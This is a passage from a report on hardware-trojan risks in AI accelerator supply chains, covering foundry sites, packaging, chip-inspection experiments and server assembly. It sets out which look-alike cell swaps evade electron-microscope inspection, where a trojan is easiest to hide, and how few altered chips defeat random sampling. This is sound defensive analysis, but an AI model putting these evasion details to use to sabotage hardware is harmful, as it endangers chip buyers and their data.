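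The first foundry sees all the gates but not how most of them connect. It therefore has trouble telling which gates handle an encryption key and which do routine arithmetic, so it doesn't know where to attach a trojan. In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri showed that the foundry could often guess the missing connections, because design software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short. Using this and similar patterns, they correctly restored 96 percent of the missing connections in their test circuits. Designers can mislead the foundry by breaking these patterns, but doing so makes the chip somewhat slower and larger.

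The same year, Frank Imeson and colleagues proposed a way to measure the remaining secrecy. They called a circuit *k*-secure if, for each gate, the foundry sees at least *k* gates that could be it, even with the full list of connections. An attacker who needs one particular gate must then accept a 1-in-*k* chance of picking it or alter all *k* candidates, which makes the change easier to find. This protects less against sabotage of an accelerator, because much of the chip consists of repeated arithmetic units and memory blocks that an engineer can recognize by shape, and a saboteur may not care which copy fails.

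The handover is very hard with advanced processes because the second plant has to align its first layer with the wires beneath it to within a few nanometers, on wafers processed on another company's machines. If the second plant takes over at the lowest wires, it must be nearly as advanced as the foundry that the buyer distrusts. Taking over higher up, where the wires are wider, is easier but lets the first foundry see more of the chip's connections. Each company can also blame the other for chips that don't work. No AI chipmaker has announced that it uses the method.

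### Intel's Secure Enclave

The Pentagon has instead paid for advanced production inside one American company. In September 2024, Intel announced that it would receive up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the US government (Intel, 2024). Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* that the Pentagon oversees the program and wants a production capability suited to military requirements.

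The money came from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Agencies had earlier disputed who was responsible for it, according to Fortune (2024). Because Congress required the CHIPS program to pay, Intel's separate commercial grant shrank from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*.

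In August 2025 the Trump administration turned much of this support into an investment. The government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, for about a tenth of the company's shares. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, a penalty IBM did not face when it sold its trusted plants.

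Secure Enclave uses Intel's 18A process, which is at least as advanced as the 4-nanometer-class processes used to make NVIDIA's recent accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave*, its purpose is to make chips for intelligence and military use. The secure flow covers more steps than the original IBM contract did, from design through fabrication to advanced packaging. When Coleman's panel reported in 2023, DMEA had no plan to accredit any process smaller than 12 nanometers.

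A related program, RAMP-C, paid companies to make test chips on 18A before Intel's design kit was finished. Participants included NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Intel announced in July 2026 that the program was complete and had produced and tested early prototypes for defense contractors. It described Secure Enclave as the next step, to volume production, but named no customers. That may be because of secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much the secure line is being used.

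Intel is only beginning to sign commercial customers. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reported that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan disclosed the deal on November 18 without naming the customer, which will use a later version of the process called 18A-P. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported that 70 percent of 18A chips work. Larger chips fail more often. If flaws occur at random, a chip four times the size of those Intel counted would have a yield of 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. However, accelerator designers save many flawed chips by switching off the bad parts.

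NVIDIA knows the process from its test chips and bought $5 billion of Intel stock in 2025. But the agreement behind that purchase doesn't commit NVIDIA to making any chips at Intel, and moving an accelerator there would mean redesigning it for a different process.

The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier has also returned. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry business had $293 million in revenue from outside customers and an operating loss of $2.1 billion. IBM gave up chipmaking over much smaller losses. The government's shares in Intel and its right to buy more make a similar exit less likely, but they don't make it worthwhile for Intel to keep an unprofitable fab at the leading edge.

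### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix began volume production on a 4-nanometer process in late 2024. In April 2025, NVIDIA announced that the plant had started making Blackwell, the accelerator generation NVIDIA introduced in 2024. In October 2025, NVIDIA displayed the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States and said the chip had reached volume production there.

The companies did not disclose NVIDIA's share of the output, but TSMC originally planned for the fab to make 20,000 wafers a month. A cluster of 100,000 large Blackwell accelerators, each with two processors, would need about 3,300 wafers before defects. A plant of that size could make them in five days if it made nothing else. Apple and AMD also buy chips from the plant, so NVIDIA would have to wait longer, but the fab produces chips at the scale an AI cluster needs, which the accredited fabs never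 did. The extra cost is also modest. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Phoenix cost 5 to 20 percent more than Taiwanese ones.

The Phoenix fab is a generation behind TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, uses a 3-nanometer process, which TSMC planned to introduce at its second Phoenix fab in 2027. A lab that insisted on American wafers in 2026 would therefore have to use older accelerators.

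TSMC also fits badly into the Pentagon's system of trusted suppliers. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) explains that the accepted model covered only companies owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. GlobalFoundries kept its contracts despite its Emirati investors because a board of approved American citizens controls the US business. TSMC could in principle set up a similar board in Arizona, but that board would not oversee the engineers in Taiwan who develop each process.

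### Packaging and memory

Blackwell wafers from Phoenix have gone to Taiwan, where TSMC cuts them into individual processors and packages these with memory. Its packaging process, CoWoS, places the chips side by side on a shared layer of very fine wiring. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin memory chips stacked on a base chip that manages the flow of data. Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the accelerator, has eight stacks of 12 memory chips each. With the eight base chips and two processors, the package contains 106 chips, of which the Phoenix fab makes only the processors.

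| Step | Present sites | Announced US plant |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, 4-nanometer | Taiwan and Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC's first Phoenix fab, running since late 2024 |
| Processor wafers, 3-nanometer | Taiwan | TSMC's second Phoenix fab, planned for 2027 |
| Joining processors and memory | Mainly Taiwan | Amkor in Peoria, Arizona, planned for early 2028; TSMC in Phoenix, also planned |
| SK Hynix memory | South Korea | Packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, planned for 2028 |
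| Micron memory | Japan and Taiwan | Memory fab in Boise, Idaho, with first wafers planned for 2027 |

Samsung, NVIDIA's third memory supplier, makes its stacks in South Korea. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will stack memory chips, but the wafers will still come from Korea. So even if every company keeps to its schedule, many accelerators will contain foreign memory into the next decade.

Coleman's panel rated packaging a high risk, but the Pentagon's trial of quantifiable assurance left packaging out. A state with help inside a packaging plant could substitute a memory stack it had prepared elsewhere, though a packaging worker can't rewire a finished processor. The stack's base chip is the obvious place for a trojan, because it contains logic and all the stack's data passes through it. SK Hynix has arranged for TSMC to make the base chips for its newer memory on a logic process, which allows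 more circuitry and so gives an attacker more places to hide a change. An altered base chip could corrupt weights as they pass through it, but to steal them it would need another component to send the data out.

Making the wafers in Phoenix adds a trip across the Pacific before packaging. Swapping wafers in transit is a smaller worry than tampering at the packaging plant, because the replacement wafers would have to come from another advanced fab. At the plant, an attacker only needs to replace a part that already comes from somewhere other than the Phoenix fab.

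Intel could shorten the route because it has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, Intel's method of connecting chips through small silicon bridges. Intel (2026) presented the deal as part of a wider collaboration on Microsoft's cloud servers. Intel also packages chips in Malaysia, so a customer who cares about location would have to name the plant in the contract. An accelerator that Intel fabricated and packaged in the United States would still need HBM from the same three suppliers.

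### What an American location changes

A fab in Arizona operates under American law. A foreign government has much less power to compel its managers, American prosecutors can charge an employee who tampers with a chip, and counterintelligence officers can question the staff. A lab worried about China probably gains more from the fab's distance from Chinese intelligence services than from the change in jurisdiction, because those services have recruited people in Taiwan for decades and Taiwan's government is not the attacker. For a lab outside the United States, American jurisdiction may be a drawback, since the US government could compel the plant to cooperate.

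Glum, a former director of DMEA, warns that American fabrication alone will not keep malicious circuitry out of chips. The warning is right for two of the four attackers, the remote intruder and the insider. An intruder can reach a supplier's network from another continent, and an employee can edit a layout file in Phoenix as easily as in Taiwan. American fabrication also doesn't stop a trojan inserted at the design company, because NVIDIA would send the compromised design to whichever fab makes the chip.

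Glum reports no known malicious part from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. This is weak evidence that accreditation works, because nobody inspected most of those parts for careful alterations. Nobody has publicly shown such an alteration in a chip from TSMC's Taiwanese fabs either. Coleman's panel gave location little weight and recommended also buying from allies in Europe, Japan and Taiwan, with independent assessors working alongside the suppliers.

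If TSMC uses the same layout in Phoenix and Taiwan, inspectors could check for tampering by imaging chips from both sites and comparing the circuitry. A difference would suggest that one site had altered the chip. Matching samples would make a change at only one site unlikely, but the comparison would miss an edit made to the layout file before TSMC sent it to both, since that edit would appear in every sample.

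## Can inspection find an altered chip? The Bochum experiments

An inspector can check whether a foundry has altered a chip by taking it apart, photographing its circuits and comparing the pictures with the designer's layout file. The Pentagon's advisers doubted in 2005 that this would work reliably, so the Trusted Foundry program certified factories instead. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tried this kind of inspection on four chips at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. They found 37 of 40 planted differences.

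Government laboratories may have been checking chips for alterations for years, but hardly anyone had published a study that covered the whole process and released the data. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, noted that nobody had reported a hardware trojan outside a laboratory. Researchers therefore have to plant their own, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the ones a state would plant.

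### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

One member of the team, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. He couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered the layout files, changing ten cells at random positions in each. Each file then differed from its chip, as it would if a foundry had changed the chip. His colleagues searched for the differences without knowing where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

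Four of the ten changes on each chip involved filler cells, which occupy unused space and do nothing. When the chip has a working cell where the layout shows a filler, the mismatch simulates circuitry added by an attacker. The other six changes replaced one working cell with another of the same size. These counts come from the record of the published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*.

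The logic cells lie beneath all the wiring, so the team reached them from the back of the chip. They milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with a chemical and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. This is quicker than stripping off the wiring from the front, but the pictures will not show an attack that reroutes a wire and leaves the cells alone.

The 65-nanometer chip alone took 4,225 pictures, which software stitched into one image. Small stitching errors distorted the image, so the team had to correct its perspective before it would line up with the layout. A program then cut out the picture of every cell. Where the layout showed a filler, the program looked for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wires above it and appear as bright dots. It compared each working cell with a reference picture of the same cell type, taken from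 elsewhere on the chip, and flagged any that looked different. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (square mm) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
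| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Comparison (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The 517 false alarms are few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused some of them, affecting 161 cells in all. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. An inspector can't rule out tampering in a covered cell by looking at the picture again, and needs a second chip that is clean in that spot.

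All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade-fair organization COMPAMED that better image processing or a more advanced microscope might fix this, though such a microscope would cost several million dollars. A better microscope would help if the program missed the cells because the pictures were too blurry, but not if the cells themselves looked alike.

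### Opposite functions, identical pictures

In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker and Moos, published a new analysis of the same pictures. To separate blur from real similarity, they lined up 50 copies of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of the copies, so a speck of dust on one copy was ignored. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that lined up. A score of 1 means that the via patterns are identical.

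The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three larger processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometers. Five pairs of cells at 28 nanometers scored 1, as did one pair at 90 and one at 40. A sharper image of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in these pairs, because their vias are in the same places. In most of the closest pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. Poor image quality caused part of the trouble at 28 nanometers, but the cells were also more alike.

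The new method also improved detection by flagging a cell if its image fitted another cell type better than the type named in the layout. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells this way, including the three that the first study had missed. The first study had already found all 16 added cells. The number of cells wrongly flagged as replaced fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometers and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometers. But it rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometers, where the program misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods together.

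A perfect result on this dataset is weak evidence that a method would detect a real attack, because Moos chose his changes at random and such changes rarely involve an identical pair of cells. An attacker who knows the cell library would choose those pairs on purpose. When the researchers tested swaps within the five identical pairs at 28 nanometers, their method missed a large share of them.

To show the consequence, they designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of a small open-source processor. Swapping two or three cells, with no new wiring, removed the barrier that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, where a processor holds its encryption keys. This backdoor is always open, so someone would notice it as soon as a program reached something it should not have been able to. The researchers say that a backdoor that waits for a trigger would need many more changes,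 which would give an inspector more chances to find one, unless all the changes were invisible too.

They propose leaving the look-alike cells out of the design. An attacker could still take such a cell from the foundry's library, but the design would no longer contain the cell it resembles, so inspection would reveal the substitution. On the 28-nanometer design, this meant excluding nine cell types, which made the chip 0.013 percent larger, worsened its timing by 0.047 percent and raised its power use by 0.022 percent. Each library needs only one analysis. Foundries could also solve the problem for all their customers by giving every type of cell its own via pattern.

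Excluding the cells adds so little overhead that a chip designer has no strong reason to refuse. But only the designer can do it, and only before manufacture, so it doesn't help with accelerators that a lab already owns. A lab would have to ask NVIDIA to make the change in a future generation.

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart on more advanced processes. That is plausible, since tighter spacing leaves less room for variety, but they tested four libraries and saw the jump in difficulty in only one. Intel's 18A process raises a different problem because it runs the power wiring across the back of the chip. An inspector working from that side would have to remove metal before seeing any cells.

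### From one square millimeter to an accelerator

The areas in the Bochum study were tiny. At the speed of the 28-nanometer scan, imaging the 814 square millimeters of an H100's processor would take

814 × 36 / 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours,

or about three and a half years on one microscope. The other three scans ran at between 12 and 50 hours per square millimeter, so the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to 41,000 hours. The microscope's settings matter enormously. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times for a 130-nanometer chip measuring 1.5 millimeters on each side, and they run from a few minutes to nearly 31 days. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction nearly quadrupled the time. The cells in a 4-nanometer-class accelerator are much smaller than those at 28 nanometers, so a scan that can tell them apart would take several times longer on the same equipment.

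Dividing the imaging among many microscopes would make inspection more practical. Forty microscopes could finish 30,000 hours of imaging in about a month, if each had its own piece of the chip or its own copy. At a few million dollars each, they would cost over $100 million. That is expensive for a laboratory, but it is only a few percent of the price of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and the microscopes could be reused for later inspections.

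False alarms would also grow with the area. At 91 per 0.962 square millimeters, the whole processor would produce about 77,000, and one person checking a cell every ten seconds would need a little over 200 hours to review them. A newer accelerator contains two such processors as well as the logic chips beneath its memory. A determined chipmaker or government could still inspect one accelerator thoroughly this way, but not a whole cluster.

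### How many chips to destroy

Each inspection destroys the chip, so a lab can never install a chip it has inspected this way. Becker told COMPAMED that the method is worth the expense only when a concrete suspicion already exists. He thought checking a few random chips could rule out a trojan in the rest of the production batch with high probability.

He is right about a change in the masks or the layout file, which a single sample may be enough to reveal. A second sample helps if dust or a bad picture hid the change on the first. More samples don't help find a look-alike cell, because it looks legitimate on every chip.

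The argument fails if the attacker has altered only a few chips. Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accelerators and a state has tampered with 8 of them, enough to fill one common type of server, which can hold a complete copy of a large model. If the lab destroys 100 at random, its chance of including at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − 8/100,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8 percent.

Inspectors would have to destroy about 8,300 accelerators for an even chance of finding an altered chip. At $30,000 each, the accelerators would cost about $250 million, excluding the cost of microscopy.

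*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could do this by keeping a second set of masks and using it for part of a batch. Masks for an advanced process cost many millions of dollars, which would deter most attackers but not one with a billion-dollar budget. The foundry would find it hard to alter only 8 chips, because it processes whole wafers, and a wafer holds about 60 large processors. With 60 altered chips among the 100,000, the chance of finding one in a sample of 100 rises to about 6 percent. That is still poor, but an attacker who must avoid discovery might hesitate.

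Regular inspection would therefore lead a careful attacker to send a few altered parts to one address instead of altering the masks. The lab should also choose its own samples from the delivered goods, because a supplier that chooses them can pick unaltered ones.

### Tests that leave the chip working

The sampling problem disappears if a lab can test every chip and then use it. Electrical testing does this cheaply, and chipmakers already use it to check every chip for defects, but these tests have almost no chance of setting off a trojan's well-chosen trigger. Many chips also test themselves and compress the results into a short signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) deals with trojans that exploit the possibility of an altered circuit producing the same signature as a clean one. Designers can add circuits to detect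 tampering, but whoever alters the chip can alter those as well.

Power measurements can in principle reveal a trojan before it is triggered, because extra circuitry draws some current. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, a 2025 paper from the University of Illinois Chicago, notes that small differences in manufacture, voltage and temperature blur the signal, and that a suspicious reading gives little idea of where on the chip the problem lies. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the 1,000-transistor kill switch that Brett Hamilton described to Congress would be one part in 80 million. Two unaltered chips from the same wafer differ in power draw by far more than that. Swapping a cell for its opposite adds almost no transistors and is probably even harder to detect.

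Other researchers image the magnetic field above a running chip to see where current flows. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* applied this method to programmable chips, adding small circuits to simulate a foundry's changes. It assumes that the inspector has no clean chip for comparison. Sorting chips by their differences could expose a few altered ones in a large delivery, but not a change to the masks, which would affect every chip made from them.

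X-rays can in principle show a chip's interior in detail without destroying it. But according to Dorschel and colleagues, the sharpest methods need a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator, and the alternatives lack resolution. Becker expects X-ray methods to improve. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an infrared camera can photograph a chip's interior from behind, but the wavelength is around 1,000 nanometers, several times the size of a modern logic cell. Infrared pictures could still confirm that the right kind of chip is in the package, and perhaps that nobody has added a large block of circuitry.

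These pictures might not show a change in the dopants, the traces of other elements that make silicon conduct. A foundry can change the dopants to alter how a transistor behaves without changing any visible shape. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that some electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues think that imaging them evenly across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. They left dopant attacks out of their study partly because the attacker would have to interfere with the production process, which takes more access or more accomplices than editing a file.

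A lab that wants to test every accelerator can therefore use only electrical and power measurements, which miss the most carefully designed changes. These measurements are still worth making because they are cheap and an attacker has to design around them.

### Finding a backdoor before manufacture

The Bochum researchers assumed that the layout file was clean. If a trojan entered during design, the picture of the chip will match the file, so someone has to find the trojan in the design itself.

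Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a circuit obeys certain rules, for example that an encryption key never reaches an output pin. Such a proof is much stronger than a test because it covers every input. But proofs for large circuits take a great deal of computation, and they cover only the rules someone thought to write down. Engineers can also prove that two versions of a circuit do the same thing, which is useful only if they trust one of them.

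Learned detectors do not need written rules. A researcher trains a neural network on circuits with and without trojans, then uses it to find suspicious patterns in a new design. These detectors score well on public benchmarks, but the benchmark circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while a modern chip has tens or hundreds of millions.

Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, tested three detectors on seven bigger circuits, ranging from 30,000 to 1.8 million nodes. They built a program that finds signals that rarely change and attaches trojan-like patterns to them. The patterns have the structure of a trigger and a payload but leave the chip's behavior unchanged, so the researchers could share them safely. They trained the detectors on the small public benchmarks and then ran them on the bigger circuits, which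 contained trojan patterns that were not in the training data.

The oldest detector, HW2VEC, could process only the three smallest designs. On the smallest, it detected that something was rarely active but located it in the wrong place. On the next smallest, it did no better than chance with the rarest signals. A second detector, Netwise, could process all seven designs but was less sensitive on the four largest. The third, NetVGE, found some of the affected regions in the larger designs, with an accuracy of 49 to 70 percent, but did not identify the exact trigger.

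The researchers state in their abstract that the detectors failed. That is fair for HW2VEC and somewhat harsh on NetVGE, although random guessing would achieve an accuracy near 50 percent if clean and altered regions were equally common. They had created NetVGE themselves, and one of them had worked on Netwise, so they had little reason to make those two look bad. They blame the way the detectors work more than the shortage of training data. A trojan's trigger can be many gates away from its effect, and a detector has to split a large circuit into pieces to fit it into memory, which often cuts the connection between trigger and effect. Even the largest design was much smaller than an accelerator.

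*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (September 2026) traces the flow of signals through a netlist and looks for structures that trojans tend to share, without needing a clean chip for comparison. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (September 2026) warns that reusing the same benchmarks can make a detector seem better than it is. If the detector was trained on close relatives of the trojans in the test, a good score may only reflect memorization.

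Some newer tools use language models to help engineers examine design code. VeriChat, from the University of Florida, searches a library of 28,221 research papers, answers questions about chip security and runs checks on uploaded designs. In a demonstration, its developers hid a backdoor in part of an encryption circuit. VeriChat detected the extra memory elements, reproduced the leak of the key and proved that the circuit could reveal it.

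Antipov (2026), in *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды*, a Russian news report on the tool, objects that the people who ran the demonstration had planted the backdoor themselves. The backdoor was also easy to find, because random inputs would trigger it about six times in every hundred million clock cycles, or about 60 times a second on a chip running at a billion cycles a second. An ordinary test could have caught it. VeriChat answered about 88 percent of questions correctly, but this figure doesn't measure what share of backdoors it finds.

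Even so, tools of this kind have one advantage over the older detectors. They can analyze the code together with its documentation and try to work out what an unexplained register is for, which is how a human reviewer finds a backdoor. But a lab doesn't have NVIDIA's design code to give them.

### The vendor holds the clean copy

The Bochum researchers had a golden reference because Moos had designed the chips and kept the layout files. Other laboratories compare against a chip they believe is unaltered, but someone must first verify this. The surest way is to take the chip apart, but that check also requires the layout file.

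NVIDIA holds the layout files for its accelerators and has strong commercial reasons to keep them secret. The foundry holds the details of the cell library, and the memory makers hold their own layouts, so inspecting a complete package would require files from several companies. Inspectors of server boards face the same problem on a smaller scale. A lab that tests its accelerators on arrival usually has only the vendor's description of how they should behave.

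The vendor might not have to reveal everything, though. The Bochum team published only reduced layout files, which give the outline of each cell and an anonymous label shared by cells of the same type. The files omit the wiring and the function of each cell. Dorschel and colleagues found every replaced cell with these files. NVIDIA could give a similar file to an independent laboratory and disclose far less than its full design.

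The reduced file identifies cell types only by anonymous labels, so the laboratory has to learn what each type should look like from the chip under inspection. If someone had changed every copy of one type, the laboratory would treat the altered version as the standard and miss the change. Reference shapes from the foundry would fix this, unless the foundry is the attacker.

The inspector must also compare the chip with the right version of the layout file. If an intruder edits the file on its way to TSMC, the altered chip will match TSMC's copy, so the inspector needs NVIDIA's original to find the change. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that companies authenticate the file when they submit it and log every later change. These precautions establish which version to use, and they cost little compared with buying many microscopes.

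## Where AI servers are assembled: Taiwan, China, Mexico and Texas

An accelerator that matches its layout file exactly still passes through several more factories before it reaches a lab. The contract manufacturers that run these factories are mostly Taiwanese, and they used to do much of this work in China. China's share of US purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4 percent in 2017 to 2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026). Most imported servers now come from Taiwan and Mexico, and plants in Texas have begun production, but the manufacture of parts has moved much less than assembly.

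### From accelerator to finished rack

NVIDIA's current rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 accelerators so closely that they can work almost as one. More than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to it, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes who builds the system at each step.

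The sealed accelerator packages, which come mainly from Taiwan, go first to a board plant, where machines mount two accelerators and one general-purpose processor on a circuit board. The plant then covers the entire board with a single cold plate, a metal block that coolant runs through. The main suppliers of these boards are Wistron and Hon Hai (which trades as Foxconn).

Two boards go into each tray, along with network cards, a power converter and management modules. In the previous generation, workers routed delicate cables through the tray, which took about two hours. Rubin's modules plug directly into a board across the middle, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says assembly takes five minutes. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated lines for this. Smaller companies can assemble their trays by hand or have one of the three build them.

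Many more companies do the last step, installing 18 of these trays in a rack with nine switch trays, power supplies and cooling pipes. A tariff ruling for Pegatron describes this work for the GB300 NVL72, from the generation before Rubin. At a plant in Mexico, workers install trays from Taiwan, fill the cooling system, add the power module and network switch, and run the cables. They then test the finished rack and pack it for shipment to the United States.

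The board plant is the best place for an attacker to add a component or substitute a chip, because machines there already attach thousands of them. At a rack plant, an attacker would more likely swap a whole module or load altered firmware. The final test checks whether the rack works, so it would not detect a dormant implant.

The cold plate makes the board harder to inspect after it leaves the first plant, because inspectors have to remove the plate, which disturbs the liquid metal that carries heat away from the accelerators. A lab could do this to a few samples but is very unlikely to do it to every board in a cluster. The new design also helps, because trays from an automated line should all look the same, so an odd one stands out, and workers have little time alone with each tray.

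### Working plants and announced ones

The main contract manufacturers have these roles and sites:

| Company | Role in Vera Rubin | Server plants in Taiwan and Mexico | US plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Boards, automated trays, racks | Taiwan, Ciudad Juárez, Guadalajara | Houston, Texas |
| Wistron | Boards, automated trays, racks | Taiwan, Ciudad Juárez | Fort Worth, Texas; volume production of boards since July 2026 |
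| Quanta | Automated trays, racks | Taiwan; no Mexican plant as of April 2025 | California and Tennessee |
| Wiwynn | Racks | Taiwan, Ciudad Juárez | Socorro, Texas; opened September 2026 |
| Pegatron | Racks | Taiwan, Ciudad Juárez | Georgetown, Texas; announced in 2025 |

Wistron's Fort Worth plant matters most for hardware integrity because it makes the boards. It opened on July 21, 2026. *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) calls it the first US mass-production site among NVIDIA's contract manufacturers, which implies that Foxconn's Houston factory was not yet mass-producing for NVIDIA. The Fort Worth plant makes GB300 boards, and Rubin boards are to follow. NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth* gives a target of tens of thousands of boards a month by the end of the year. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 50,000 boards, so at 20,000 a month the plant could supply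 that cluster in two and a half months.

Most of the other Texas figures count plans as well as factories. *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026) counted the property deals and investment plans that eight Taiwanese manufacturers had disclosed since January 2024. These made up nearly half of the companies' commitments to US factory sites. NVIDIA has pledged to make "up to" $500 billion of AI systems in the United States, which sets a maximum but no minimum. Wiwynn's plant in Socorro, near El Paso, has officially opened, according to *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026).

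Taiwan remains the center of AI server assembly. By NVIDIA's count, more than a million rack components for Vera Rubin come together there from 25 factory sites.

### Why the work moved to Mexico and Texas

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs of up to 32 percent on servers from Taiwan, while servers from Mexico could enter duty-free under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, expected Mexico to benefit and thought assembly in the United States might shrink as costs rose. The administration exempted computers within ten days, but a company planning a factory could not count on the exemption lasting.

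Mexico did gain, because the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) treats servers unusually favorably. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling for Pegatron, U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided that the Taiwanese trays give the server rack its essential character and that assembly in Mexico does not turn them into a new product. For anti-dumping-style penalties and other special duties, the rack therefore counts as Taiwanese. But the agreement counts "digital processing units" as North American whenever they arrive from a member country, so the rack still qualifies for USMCA treatment, wherever its parts came from.

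Besides tariffs, *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), an article on a trade-law blog, cites lower wages, nearness to American data centers and a wish to rely less on Taiwan as reasons to assemble servers in Mexico. A container unloaded at Los Angeles can reach Mexico in under two days, and trucks can take the finished racks, some weighing over two tonnes, to most of the United States. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA also strongly encouraged the Taiwanese companies to build there. Large buyers can evidently influence where their servers are built, though they seem to have used that influence mainly to get servers faster and more cheaply.

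The prediction about American assembly was wrong, at least for NVIDIA's boards. When the Fort Worth plant opened, Wistron's chairman, Simon Lin, called US manufacturing unavoidable (Lee, 2026, *Wistron chairman says US manufacturing is unavoidable*). The rules could change again, and a lab that approves a plant today may receive its next order from a different country. In November 2026 the administration proposed maximum tariffs of 20 to 40 percent on 14 trading partners, including China, Japan and the European Union (杨, 2026, *美国10月贸易逆差创一年半新高*).

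### What the import figures leave out

The Swiss bank UBS and the Mexican bank Banamex have both studied this trade, and Banamex has the most recent breakdown by country. The table shows Banamex's figures for servers alongside Opportimes' (2026) figures for all computers and figures for computer parts from US Trade Numbers' *Imports*.

| Source of US imports | Computers, 2025 | Share of servers, January–June 2026 | Share of computer parts, January–August 2025 |
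|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $89.9 billion | 34.5% | 5% |
| Taiwan | $85.5 billion | 36% | 50% |
| Vietnam | $33.8 billion | Not listed | 14% |
| Thailand | $20.8 billion | Not listed | 1% |
| China | $10.8 billion | Not listed | 8% |
| South Korea | Not listed | Not listed | 11% |

Mexico overtook Taiwan as the top AI server exporter in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026). The dollar amounts are less certain than the ranking. Banamex put Mexico's server exports to the United States at $60.4 billion for the half-year and Taiwan's at $72.2 billion, a much wider gap than its percentages imply. The trade-law article gives Mexico only $46.9 billion for seven months. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) gives the same amount for five months, which fits better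 with Banamex's total. Any figure will soon be out of date because the trade is growing so fast. U.S. computer imports rose by $6.9 billion between June and July, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026).

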